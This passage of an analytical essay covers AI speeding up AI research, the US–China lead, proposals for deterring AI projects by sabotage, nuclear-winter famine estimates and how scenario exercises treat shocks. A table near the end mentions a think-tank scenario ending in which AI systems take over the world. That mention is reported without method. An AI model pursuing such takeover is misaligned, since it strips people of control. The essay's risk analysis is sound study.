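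Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

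Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster the researchers themselves must be. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

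Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the present figure at about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If this acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

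Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. A doubling in the pace of progress without such a shortage rules out only the strongest version of this objection to an explosion. The distinction matters here because a rival would have far more time to react to steady progress at twice the old rate than to an explosion.

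Other companies' evidence is mixed. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, here the company's own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

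At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. His remark does not necessarily conflict with the October report, which is based on measurements, because he was describing newer models. There is good evidence of a rapid speed-up at one company, but an industry-wide speed-up is only a possibility.

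### How far ahead is the leader?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The best Chinese models are still some months behind as of December 2026.

A lag measured in months can understate how much a gap in capability has grown. Suppose China starts seven months behind and keeps its old pace while the United States doubles its own. After a year, the American lead has grown from 7 to 19 months of progress at the old pace. But the United States passed China's new level only nine and a half months earlier, so the lag has grown by two and a half months. If both countries double their pace, China needs half as long to reach the level the United States has now.

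Comparisons of public models also leave out the models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Beijing could therefore underestimate the American lead, or suspect a larger one than exists. Washington has the same problem with unreleased Chinese models.

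A laggard can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers, often obtained through ordinary paid access. It can also steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A company that withholds its best model prevents distillation by outsiders but not theft.

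They also argue that perhaps no single advance in capability would be decisive. An AI system might let its owner dominate a country with far weaker AI, but not one that is only slightly behind. A seven-month lead is therefore alarming mainly if an intelligence explosion would make it much larger before the rival could copy anything.

### From better AI to military power

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting a general-purpose technology broadly matters more to a country's rise than inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much chemical innovation, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry, a spread that depended on having many ordinary mechanical engineers. On this view, a country that is seven months behind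 but uses AI more widely could end up stronger.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with those methods, and adopting the products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors, which they would have had to do even if the motors had been better.

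Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who consider it rather unlikely that any country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength still depends on large numbers of important weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

These arguments are strongest for economic growth and for forces that have to buy equipment and train people. They are weaker where a small team needs to solve a problem only once. Generous and colleagues give the examples of breaking codes and identifying undersea vehicles, where proposed solutions are easy to check. They estimate that it might cost a million dollars to have half a dozen experts pursue one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers, the problem on which some codes depend. AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly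 all will be useless, but one success would be enough. AI companies found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, which shows that such successes happen.

Even a breakthrough of that kind would not disarm a nuclear power by itself. Generous and colleagues also complained in November 2025 that American defence organisations could make little use of the most powerful models because they lacked computing infrastructure and flexible procurement. In the near term, a rival therefore has most reason to fear a shift in espionage and cyber attack, where a lead of a few months could matter.

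### Deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that something like it already exists among the great powers.

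The threatened measures become more severe in stages. A state begins by spying on rival projects to learn how advanced they are. If one looks dangerous, the state covertly interferes with the model's training, perhaps through an insider. If that fails, it turns to open cyber attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks on the data centres. To keep such a conflict limited, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

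The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy attacks, but a saboteur has to act before the rival gains its advantage, and so has to predict what a project will achieve. Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, raised doubts in a 2025 commentary about how stable deterrence by sabotage would be.

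Critics also doubt that governments could agree on what would justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting until AI is improving itself would leave too little time to respond, and that the limit should be set earlier. Recent events support his worry. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with no obvious point during that rise for a foreign government to intervene.

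Even a written threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always involved some ambiguity and that governments can reduce it by talking to each other. Their argument is reasonable when ambiguity makes a rival cautious, but less reassuring if two governments read the same evidence differently and one of them attacks.

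In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether a state could see enough of a rival's project, or disrupt it for long enough. If a six-month training run is spread equally over ten data centres and work can move freely between them, disabling three at the start would extend the run to about eight and a half months. A rival seven months behind would have to disable six to delay the run by at least as long as its own lag. The leader would also keep its algorithms and staff, and could replace some of the lost computers before the run ended.

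Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the largest projects to need too much computing power to hide, and think spies could learn a good deal about them. They also reply that a threat can deter without being certain to succeed, since a company might not risk billions of dollars on a project that a rival could ruin. But spies can find a building more easily than they can judge the AI inside it. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data, and its estimates of the speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A foreign intelligence agency that stole the same data could reach any conclusion in that range.

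The threat is probably most credible at its lower levels, such as covert interference with an AI project. American agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into networks that run power, water and transport in the United States, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Washington did not respond with force. Covert interference with an AI project might provoke a similarly limited response, though the risk of escalation would be greater if the data centre also ran military systems.

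### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for a physical attack on an AI project. The attackers in these four cases had nuclear weapons, and the countries they attacked did not.

| Target | Attacker | What the attack hit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | Israel | The unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad | Iraq did not retaliate directly, but expanded its secret weapons work |
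| Syria, September 2007 | Israel | A reactor under construction in the eastern desert | Syria denied it was a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Enrichment plants and other nuclear and military sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed after 12 days |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Israel and the United States | Thousands of targets across the country | A much larger war |

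These cases show that governments sometimes attack to prevent a future threat, even when success is uncertain, and that the benefit can be short-lived. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the 1981 raid increased Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel went back to war with Iran only eight months after the 2025 strikes.

Governments have been more careful with stronger opponents. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, although it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had only a few.

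Having nuclear weapons does not protect a country's sensitive sites from every attack. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona while under heavy bombardment itself. Ukraine damaged Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. Both attackers were already at war, so these cases suggest data centres could become targets in a war over Taiwan. They are much weaker evidence that China or the United States would start a war by bombing a data centre.

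AI projects also make poorer targets than reactors. Destroying a reactor can set a programme back by years, whereas a company can store copies of a finished model in several places. An attacker would risk nuclear retaliation for a delay that might last only months. A government might still accept that risk if it feared for its survival and believed those months were decisive.

### What would change this estimate

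The risk of a preventive attack would look higher if METR or another evaluator found a similar speed-up at several companies, because that would weaken the case that Anthropic is exceptional. It would look higher still if the speed-up kept growing without faster growth in computing power, which would weaken the case that computing shortages will soon slow progress. A steadily growing gap between American and Chinese models would add to the danger, especially if companies stopped releasing their best models and neither government could tell how large the gap was.

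Military evidence should count for more than benchmark scores, which give no country a concrete reason to fear for its arsenal. A country would have such a reason if a rival used AI to track its submarines for months. Orders to move AI projects into hardened or secret sites would suggest that governments had begun to expect attacks. So would threats against data centres from officials able to carry them out.

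The risk would look lower if other companies' internal data resembled Google's October report, or if Chinese laboratories kept matching American models within a few months despite the faster pace. Agreed inspections of large data centres would also help, particularly if inspectors could see how much of the research AI was doing. An act of sabotage that both governments recognised and then settled quietly would be harder to interpret. It would show that they could contain one incident, but it might encourage them to risk another.

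## Would such a war bring civilisation down?

A single nuclear detonation would almost certainly not cause civilisation to break down, but a full exchange between great powers probably would. Experts disagree most about a regional nuclear war, largely because they disagree about the effects of the smoke.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, sets out four sizes of war: one warhead, 150 warheads between regional powers, and 400 or 2,000 between major powers. The committee assessed how well scientists understand each step from detonation to social effects. It did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout.

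### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If enough fuel lies close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of hot smoke upwards. Firestorms burned in Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima during the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

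The smoke's effect depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain and snow clear most soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 12 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which makes the air rise and carries the soot higher.

This soot absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground, so the surface cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls. Crops grow more slowly, and many fail to ripen before the first frost. The soot also damages the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet light. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) found that a small war in the tropics could damage the ozone layer more than a large one further from the equator. Famine follows once countries have used up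 their food stores and cannot import enough to replace the lost harvests.

### How many people would starve?

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They fed a climate model's results for six amounts of soot into models of crops and fisheries. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan. The largest represents a war between the United States and its allies on one side and Russia on the other, with attacks on China too.

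| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | People killed directly | Change in world food calories if farmers feed animals as usual | Change if people eat half of the animals' grain | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | −8% | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | −24% | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | −33% | −17% | 1.4 billion |
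| 37 | 250 | 127 million | −42% | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | −49% | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | −81% | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The three wars with 250 weapons differ in the power of each weapon. The calorie figures compare the second year with 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people. For the last column, Xia and colleagues assume that people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock and that all international trade in food stops. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as its own food can keep alive and gives the rest nothing.

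In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15°C at their lowest. By comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last Ice Age. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia is an exception because it relies largely on wheat, which grows about as well there in the cooler climate.

The assumed ban on food trade strongly affects the results for smaller wars. Xia and colleagues calculate that stopping the food trade in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, would have left about 5 per cent of people, roughly 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million deaths estimated for the smallest war. The cooling in that war does real harm, but the death toll mostly reflects the assumption that exporters would sell nothing.

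On the same harvest figures, even the war with 47 million tonnes of soot need not starve anyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world. Nobody expects that to happen, but the range from 2.5 billion deaths to none comes entirely from assumptions about how people behave. With 150 million tonnes of soot, no amount of sharing would feed everyone.

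### How much soot would cities produce?

All these results start with soot already high in the atmosphere. The main scientific dispute about nuclear winter is whether burning cities would put it there.

The National Academies break down the amount of soot into four factors: the area burned, the fuel on each square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the share of the burned fuel that becomes soot. Suppose 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, and 2 per cent of the burned fuel becomes soot. The fires produce about 4.2 million tonnes of soot if 160 kilograms of fuel burn on each square metre, but only about 0.26 million tonnes if 10 kilograms burn.

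Those two fuel figures come from *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a study from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory by Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues. They simulated the fires from a hundred Hiroshima-sized weapons in India and Pakistan. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon fell out of the lower atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kilograms, and 100 fires burning at once like the great wartime firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface for about four years.

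Real cities could be near either figure. One older survey put American urban areas at 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, close to the harmless case. Researchers who predict severe cooling have estimated fuel from population, at about 11 tonnes per person. In a district with 15,000 people per square kilometre, that gives 165 kilograms per square metre. This method assumes that fuel rises in proportion to population density, which is uncertain. In Washington, the amount ranged from 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use. In Kanpur, India, surveyors in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor in homes. At that density, a district would need more than five times as much floor space as land to reach 160 kilograms per square metre of land.

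The other disagreement is about how high the soot rises. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, modelled the same India–Pakistan war from the fireball onwards in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather removed it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies, so the two sides largely agree about what soot does once it is high enough.

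Critics raise the serious objection that the Los Alamos team left out moisture. When water vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat and pushes the smoke higher. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that this effect could carry smoke from a firestorm into the stratosphere in air of ordinary humidity, and they doubted that dry simulations were useful. However, condensing water also makes rain, which can wash soot out of the plume, and the National Academies call that process a major unknown. The Los Alamos team also reported in 2019 that a simulated fire with far more fuel became a firestorm but still sent little soot into the stratosphere.

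The dispute is also political. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker by damaging its own climate. If he was right, a country that used AI to disarm a rival could avoid retaliation but still face famine. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in a first-strike capability has shaped their judgement. The Livermore results don't fit his account well, because some of them show severe cooling and others do not. A United Nations panel expects to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

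### What newer models add

Newer simulations mostly test what happens after soot has risen. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) used a Canadian climate model to simulate 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of the soot disappeared in the first year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. With 24 million tonnes, the world was still about 0.6°C cooler six to fifteen years later. With 12 million tonnes, it was briefly warmer than normal in the first summer, because soot in the lower atmosphere trapped heat.

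These results are much milder than those Xia and colleagues used, but the comparison is imperfect. Cheung and colleagues simulated a war starting in January, when northern sunlight is weak, while the earlier simulations started in May. Their model also represents the stratosphere coarsely and leaves out the clumping of soot particles.

The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026) describes a harsher result from a British model, in which the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, and Russia by about 5°C, with effects lasting around six years. About 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material eventually fell on the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, so their work does not help settle whether it would.

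Estimates of how long soot would stay in the stratosphere also differ. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* that the amount would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. The Canadian model gives about three and a half years for the soot that rises highest. A country with two years of stored food would survive some of these winters but not others.

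The size of the largest war matters as much as the choice of model. The familiar figure of 150 million tonnes of soot assumes 4,400 weapons on cities, more than twice the number in the National Academies' largest war. The National Academies also think a country would probably use about half its arsenal, and want future studies to include targets outside cities. In a war that began as an attempt to disarm a rival, many weapons would hit silos and bases, often far from any city. If 1,000 of 2,000 warheads hit cities, and soot rose in proportion to the number that did, the war would produce about 34 million tonnes. Real attacks would probably hit the densest cities first and so produce more. By Xia and colleagues' estimates, even 34 million tonnes could leave well over a billion people without food.

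### Electricity, payments, fuel and fertiliser

A nuclear war would also destroy the systems that deliver food, even if the climate hardly changed. *Global industrial disruption following nuclear war* estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3 per cent of the world's industrial facilities but cut industrial output by 25 per cent, as factories elsewhere lost their suppliers. It also estimates that a war between India and Pakistan, with 85 small warheads on each side, would cut output by about 5 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Pakistan. The multiplier used to estimate these wider losses comes from only seven past disruptions, so applying it to a nuclear war is a large extrapolation.

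The failures would make each other worse. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, and power stations need fuel deliveries. Card payments need electricity and working networks, so people could be unable to buy food still on the shelves. By common estimates, about half the world's people depend for food on nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas. Xia and colleagues did not account for shortages of fuel or fertiliser. If cooling cut a country's harvest by 10 per cent and a lack of fertiliser cut what remained by 20 per cent, the harvest would fall by 28 per cent in total.

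An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. It can damage electronics and send strong currents through long power lines, which may burn out transformers. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Countries depend on far more electronics today, but nobody has seen a pulse hit a modern country, and estimates of the damage vary widely.

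Recovery takes much longer when equipment has to be replaced. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating switches by hand. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States, shut down for about six days after a cyber attack in 2021. Puerto Rico needed about 11 months to reconnect its last customers after a hurricane wrecked its grid in 2017, even with help from the mainland. Manufacturers often take two years or more to deliver a large transformer. After a major nuclear war, many countries would need transformers at the same time and some of the factories would be gone, so nobody can give a reliable recovery time.

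No known cyber attack has by itself caused a lasting national failure. The Ukrainian state kept functioning and fighting after the attack on Viasat's satellite network that Wan describes. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused around $10 billion of damage worldwide, but most of the companies it hit were working again within weeks.

This record is reassuring about attacks on a single system, but it is weaker evidence about a simultaneous attack on power, payments and communications, especially one that used AI to find many weaknesses at once. Malicious software can also destroy machines, as Stuxnet did in Iran. But the victim of a cyber attack would still have its buildings, engineers and foreign suppliers. A cyber attack alone could plausibly cause a national disaster lasting months. To cause a global breakdown, it would probably have to start a war or destroy equipment in many countries faster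 than the world could replace it.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

Cities and countries have recovered from terrible destruction. Trams were running again in part of Hiroshima within days of the bomb, and by the late 1950s the city had more people than before the war. West Germany and Japan had both passed their pre-war output by the end of the 1950s. The National Academies point out that countries also founded the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund around 1945, and that world trade then grew rapidly.

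Many countries would escape direct attack in almost any nuclear war. Most of South America, Africa and Oceania contains few likely targets and would cool less than the north. Engineers, doctors and farmers live everywhere, and technical knowledge exists in millions of copies. Governments could ration stored food and slaughter animals early to save grain. Farmers in New England did something similar after the eruption of Tambora in 1815 ruined their harvests. The eruption caused famine and unrest in several parts of the world, but societies survived.

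The post-war recoveries were helped by the United States, which came out of the Second World War with its industry intact and supplied food, money and machines. After a war that destroyed American, European and Russian cities, and perhaps Chinese ones, no country would be able to help on that scale. Tambora is also a weak comparison for a large war, because it cooled the world less than even the smallest war that Xia and colleagues studied would.

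Surviving countries also depend on trade with those that would be destroyed. Australia could grow enough food, but it imports most of its refined fuel and much of its machinery and medicine. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, whose own suppliers are spread across several continents. The National Academies note that such links can spread a shock but can also bring help from places it did not reach. Which effect is larger depends on whether ships, banks and contracts still work.

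Further conflict could undo an early recovery. Hungry countries might seize food or fuel from their neighbours, and Xia and colleagues expect refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand. Some states would still have nuclear weapons. A government that had lost its capital might be unable to surrender or make its own forces stop fighting. These dangers are hard to assess because people have responded to past disasters with both violence and cooperation.

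### Physics, crops and people

The physics of how soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet is well understood, and laboratories that dispute nuclear winter also find that it would. How much soot the fires would produce is less certain, because nobody has good measurements of how a modern city burns after a nuclear explosion. A 1990 estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc ranged from 20 to 290 million tonnes.

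Crop models are less reliable than the basic climate physics. Scientists have tested them in ordinary weather, and a sudden drop of 10 or 15°C is far outside that range. Xia and colleagues' model leaves out killing frosts and extra ultraviolet light, which would make harvests worse. It also leaves out new crop varieties and emergency foods, which would help. Different models still give losses of a similar scale for the largest disaster. Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes* reports that researchers using a Penn State model expected a large war to cut world maize yields by up to 80 per cent, while Xia and colleagues put the loss of crop calories at about 90 per cent.

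Judgements about how societies would respond are the weakest part of the assessment. The National Academies find unusually large uncertainty in both the fires and the social effects. Researchers could study the fires further by surveying the fuel in cities, burning test structures and comparing plume models, but they can't test how world trade would fare after the loss of Washington and Moscow. In one modelled war, changing only the assumptions about trade, food sharing, animal feed and household waste changed the estimated deaths from 2.5 billion to none, and no experiment can show which assumptions are nearer the truth.

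### Which wars would count as a breakdown?

One nuclear detonation in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Markets would crash, and many people would flee other cities. But the fires from one explosion would not change the global climate, and nearly all of the world's industry and institutions would survive. The world could recover unless the detonation led to the use of more nuclear weapons.

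A regional war with about 100 small weapons could destroy the capacities of the countries that fought it, particularly Pakistan's. The rest of the world would most likely face a severe recession and several years of expensive food. Global society would keep most of its capacities if little soot reached the stratosphere or exporters kept selling grain. With 250 to 500 larger weapons, a breakdown becomes a real possibility. This would require most of the soot to reach the stratosphere and trade to collapse, and the evidence doesn't rule out either.

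A full exchange between great powers would probably cause a breakdown even without a nuclear winter. Hundreds of millions of people could die within days. The war would wreck many of the governments, banks, ports and laboratories that the rest of the world relies on, and no outside power could pay for rebuilding them. Any estimate of how long the loss would last depends on a judgement about societies, so a slow recovery over a few decades remains possible. If 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, most of humanity could starve within two years, and it is hard to see how present-day global society could survive that. Some people would probably survive in places such as Australia and New Zealand.

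## How scenario exercises treat sudden technology and gradual change

Few scenario writers include a full-scale nuclear war, though one would probably bring civilisation down. Their main scenarios for the coming decades mostly follow slower changes, such as weakening alliances, a warming climate and the spread of new technology. They tend to discuss sudden breakthroughs and great disasters separately, or leave them out. Since they rarely give probabilities, this choice usually reflects the design of the exercise, not an estimate of how likely a shock is.

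### What five long-running efforts have in common

*In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks* (Undheim, 2024) compares five projects that regularly produce global scenarios. They come from the oil company Shell, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Washington think tank CSIS (*Seven Revolutions*), a network of futurists called the Millennium Project (*State of the Future*), and the US National Intelligence Council (*Global Trends 2040*). Undheim interviewed people who worked on the projects and studied their publications.

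He found three good practices in all five. They base their stories on strong data, keep to plausible scenarios and avoid wild cards, and plan how to involve the people who will use the results. But he found that they lack a shared vocabulary and a theory of cascades, in which failure in one system spreads to others.

Without a theory of cascades, planners struggle to compare a sudden trigger with a slow driver. They can write that satellites fail and trade then shrinks, but they cannot say how many satellites would have to fail or whether trade would recover. In the earlier example of two power grids, the same cyber attack caused brief disruption in one country and disorder in the other. Planners who cannot explain such a difference have to guess how far a shock would spread, and may prefer to leave the shock out of the scenario.

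Undheim's evidence is limited because people who run scenario projects have reasons to defend their methods. A preference for plausible stories also doesn't have to exclude sudden events. Before the 1973 oil crisis, Shell's planners wrote scenarios with a sharp rise in the oil price because they could explain which governments would cause it and why. Experts have no similar agreement about how an AI breakthrough would affect nuclear forces.

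### One invention handled in three ways

A navy that learned in the 2030s to follow every missile submarine at sea could upset the nuclear balance, because submarines are the part of most large arsenals that is safest from attack. Someone writing scenarios for 2045 could treat this advance as an axis, a wild card or a branch point.

An axis is an uncertainty whose possible outcomes define the scenarios from the start. A planner could get four scenarios by asking whether navies can track submarines and whether the great powers are on good terms. In the two scenarios without tracking, submarines still deter attack, and relations between governments mainly affect how many weapons they build. If navies can track submarines and relations are good, governments might agree to keep sensors out of parts of the ocean. If navies can track submarines but relations are bad, governments have probably moved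 missiles onto lorries and into tunnels, built many more, and perhaps let computers order a launch.

Comparing these worlds shows how slow political change alters the effect of a technology. But the scenarios describe 2045, when every state has had years to adapt, so they leave out the dangerous months just after the invention. Readers may also think tracking has an even chance of happening because it appears in half the scenarios.

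A planner treats submarine tracking as a wild card by writing the scenarios without it and then adding it to each one. *Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026), written at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for business leaders, describes four worlds of 2050 that could be used in this way. In one of them, "Battling Blocs", rival groups of countries spend 7 per cent of world output on defence and narrowly avoid a third world war after a confrontation in the Western Pacific in 2038. If one bloc had learned to track submarines in 2037, that confrontation might have ended in war.

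In "AI Abundance", an international agency has supervised advanced AI models since 2035, and governments might be able to agree on similar controls for ocean sensors. In "Digital Darwinism", where corporations dominate, a company might own the sensors and sell the data to several governments at once.

The test shows which worlds are fragile and which precautions would help in all of them. However, it assumes the invention is equally likely in every world. Most ambitious research in "Battling Blocs" goes into defence and self-sufficiency, so a breakthrough in tracking may be most likely there, where it would do the most harm.

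A branch point splits a shared history into two paths. Suppose country A can track all of country B's submarines from January 2035. B finds out after six months and needs another 18 months to build decoys and mobile missiles. On one path, nothing serious happens before B's arsenal is safe again in January 2037. On the other, A blockades an island in March 2036, and B's frightened leaders order their forces to launch at the first warning.

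This version shows how long B is exposed and what people could do about it. If serious crises begin at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance of one during the two-year gap is 19 per cent. Shortening the gap to six months would cut it to about 5 per cent. An inspector or a spy who warned B earlier could therefore make a large difference, which would be hard to see in a description of 2045.

The drawback is that the number of paths grows quickly. Three branch points with two outcomes each produce eight paths, and ten produce 1,024. The writer has to choose a few, and readers may forget how many others there were.

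### Where AI and nuclear war appear

Five sets of scenarios published since 2021 use these methods differently. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) starts from three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise. Challenges grow gradually in three of its five scenarios, while the other two begin with severe global disruptions, according to *Scenarios for 2040*, a summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

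*International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2024) describes five scenarios that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, built by combining possible outcomes for 20 factors. *21st Century Visions* summarises Visions 2100, a French study by three foresight organisations. The study's paths divide in 2025, 2040 and around 2060, depending on whether people respond actively to problems or retreat from them, rather than on new inventions.

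*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the only one of the five exercises that is mainly about AI. Its two axes are whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several dominate. Each of its five scenarios has two endings. BCG writes four main scenarios and adds one shock to each.

| Scenario set | Horizon | Role of AI | Role of nuclear war | Treatment of breakdown |
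|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2040 | 2040 | Helps some economic blocs adapt in "Separate Silos" | Nuclear weapons spread in "Separate Silos", but large militaries avoid fighting each other | Some poor states come close to failing, and environmental disaster leads to radical reform in another scenario |
| UNIDIR | 2045 | One of several technologies that states may turn into weapons | Superpowers fight in the worst scenario, mainly with conventional weapons | International order collapses in the worst scenario, but states survive |
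| Visions 2100 | 2100 | Part of a wider technological revolution | Deterrence keeps the peace between armed blocs, and nuclear winter appears only in a footnote | Local and regional collapses multiply if people fail to act on the climate |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2028 to 2032, with one epilogue to 2196 | The main subject | Both endings of "Arms race" include nuclear threats but no nuclear attack | AI systems take over the world in one ending |
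| BCG | 2050 | Transforms the economy in two scenarios | None, though one scenario includes a narrowly avoided world war | Cyber attacks do severe damage, but a treaty and recovery follow |

Several of these scenarios bring a conflict close to nuclear war but go no further. In UNIDIR's worst scenario, "Paradise Lost", the superpowers fight each other directly, though mainly with conventional weapons, and the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe, stands at ten seconds to midnight. The scenarios describe how the world became so dangerous, but not what would happen if one of these wars turned nuclear.

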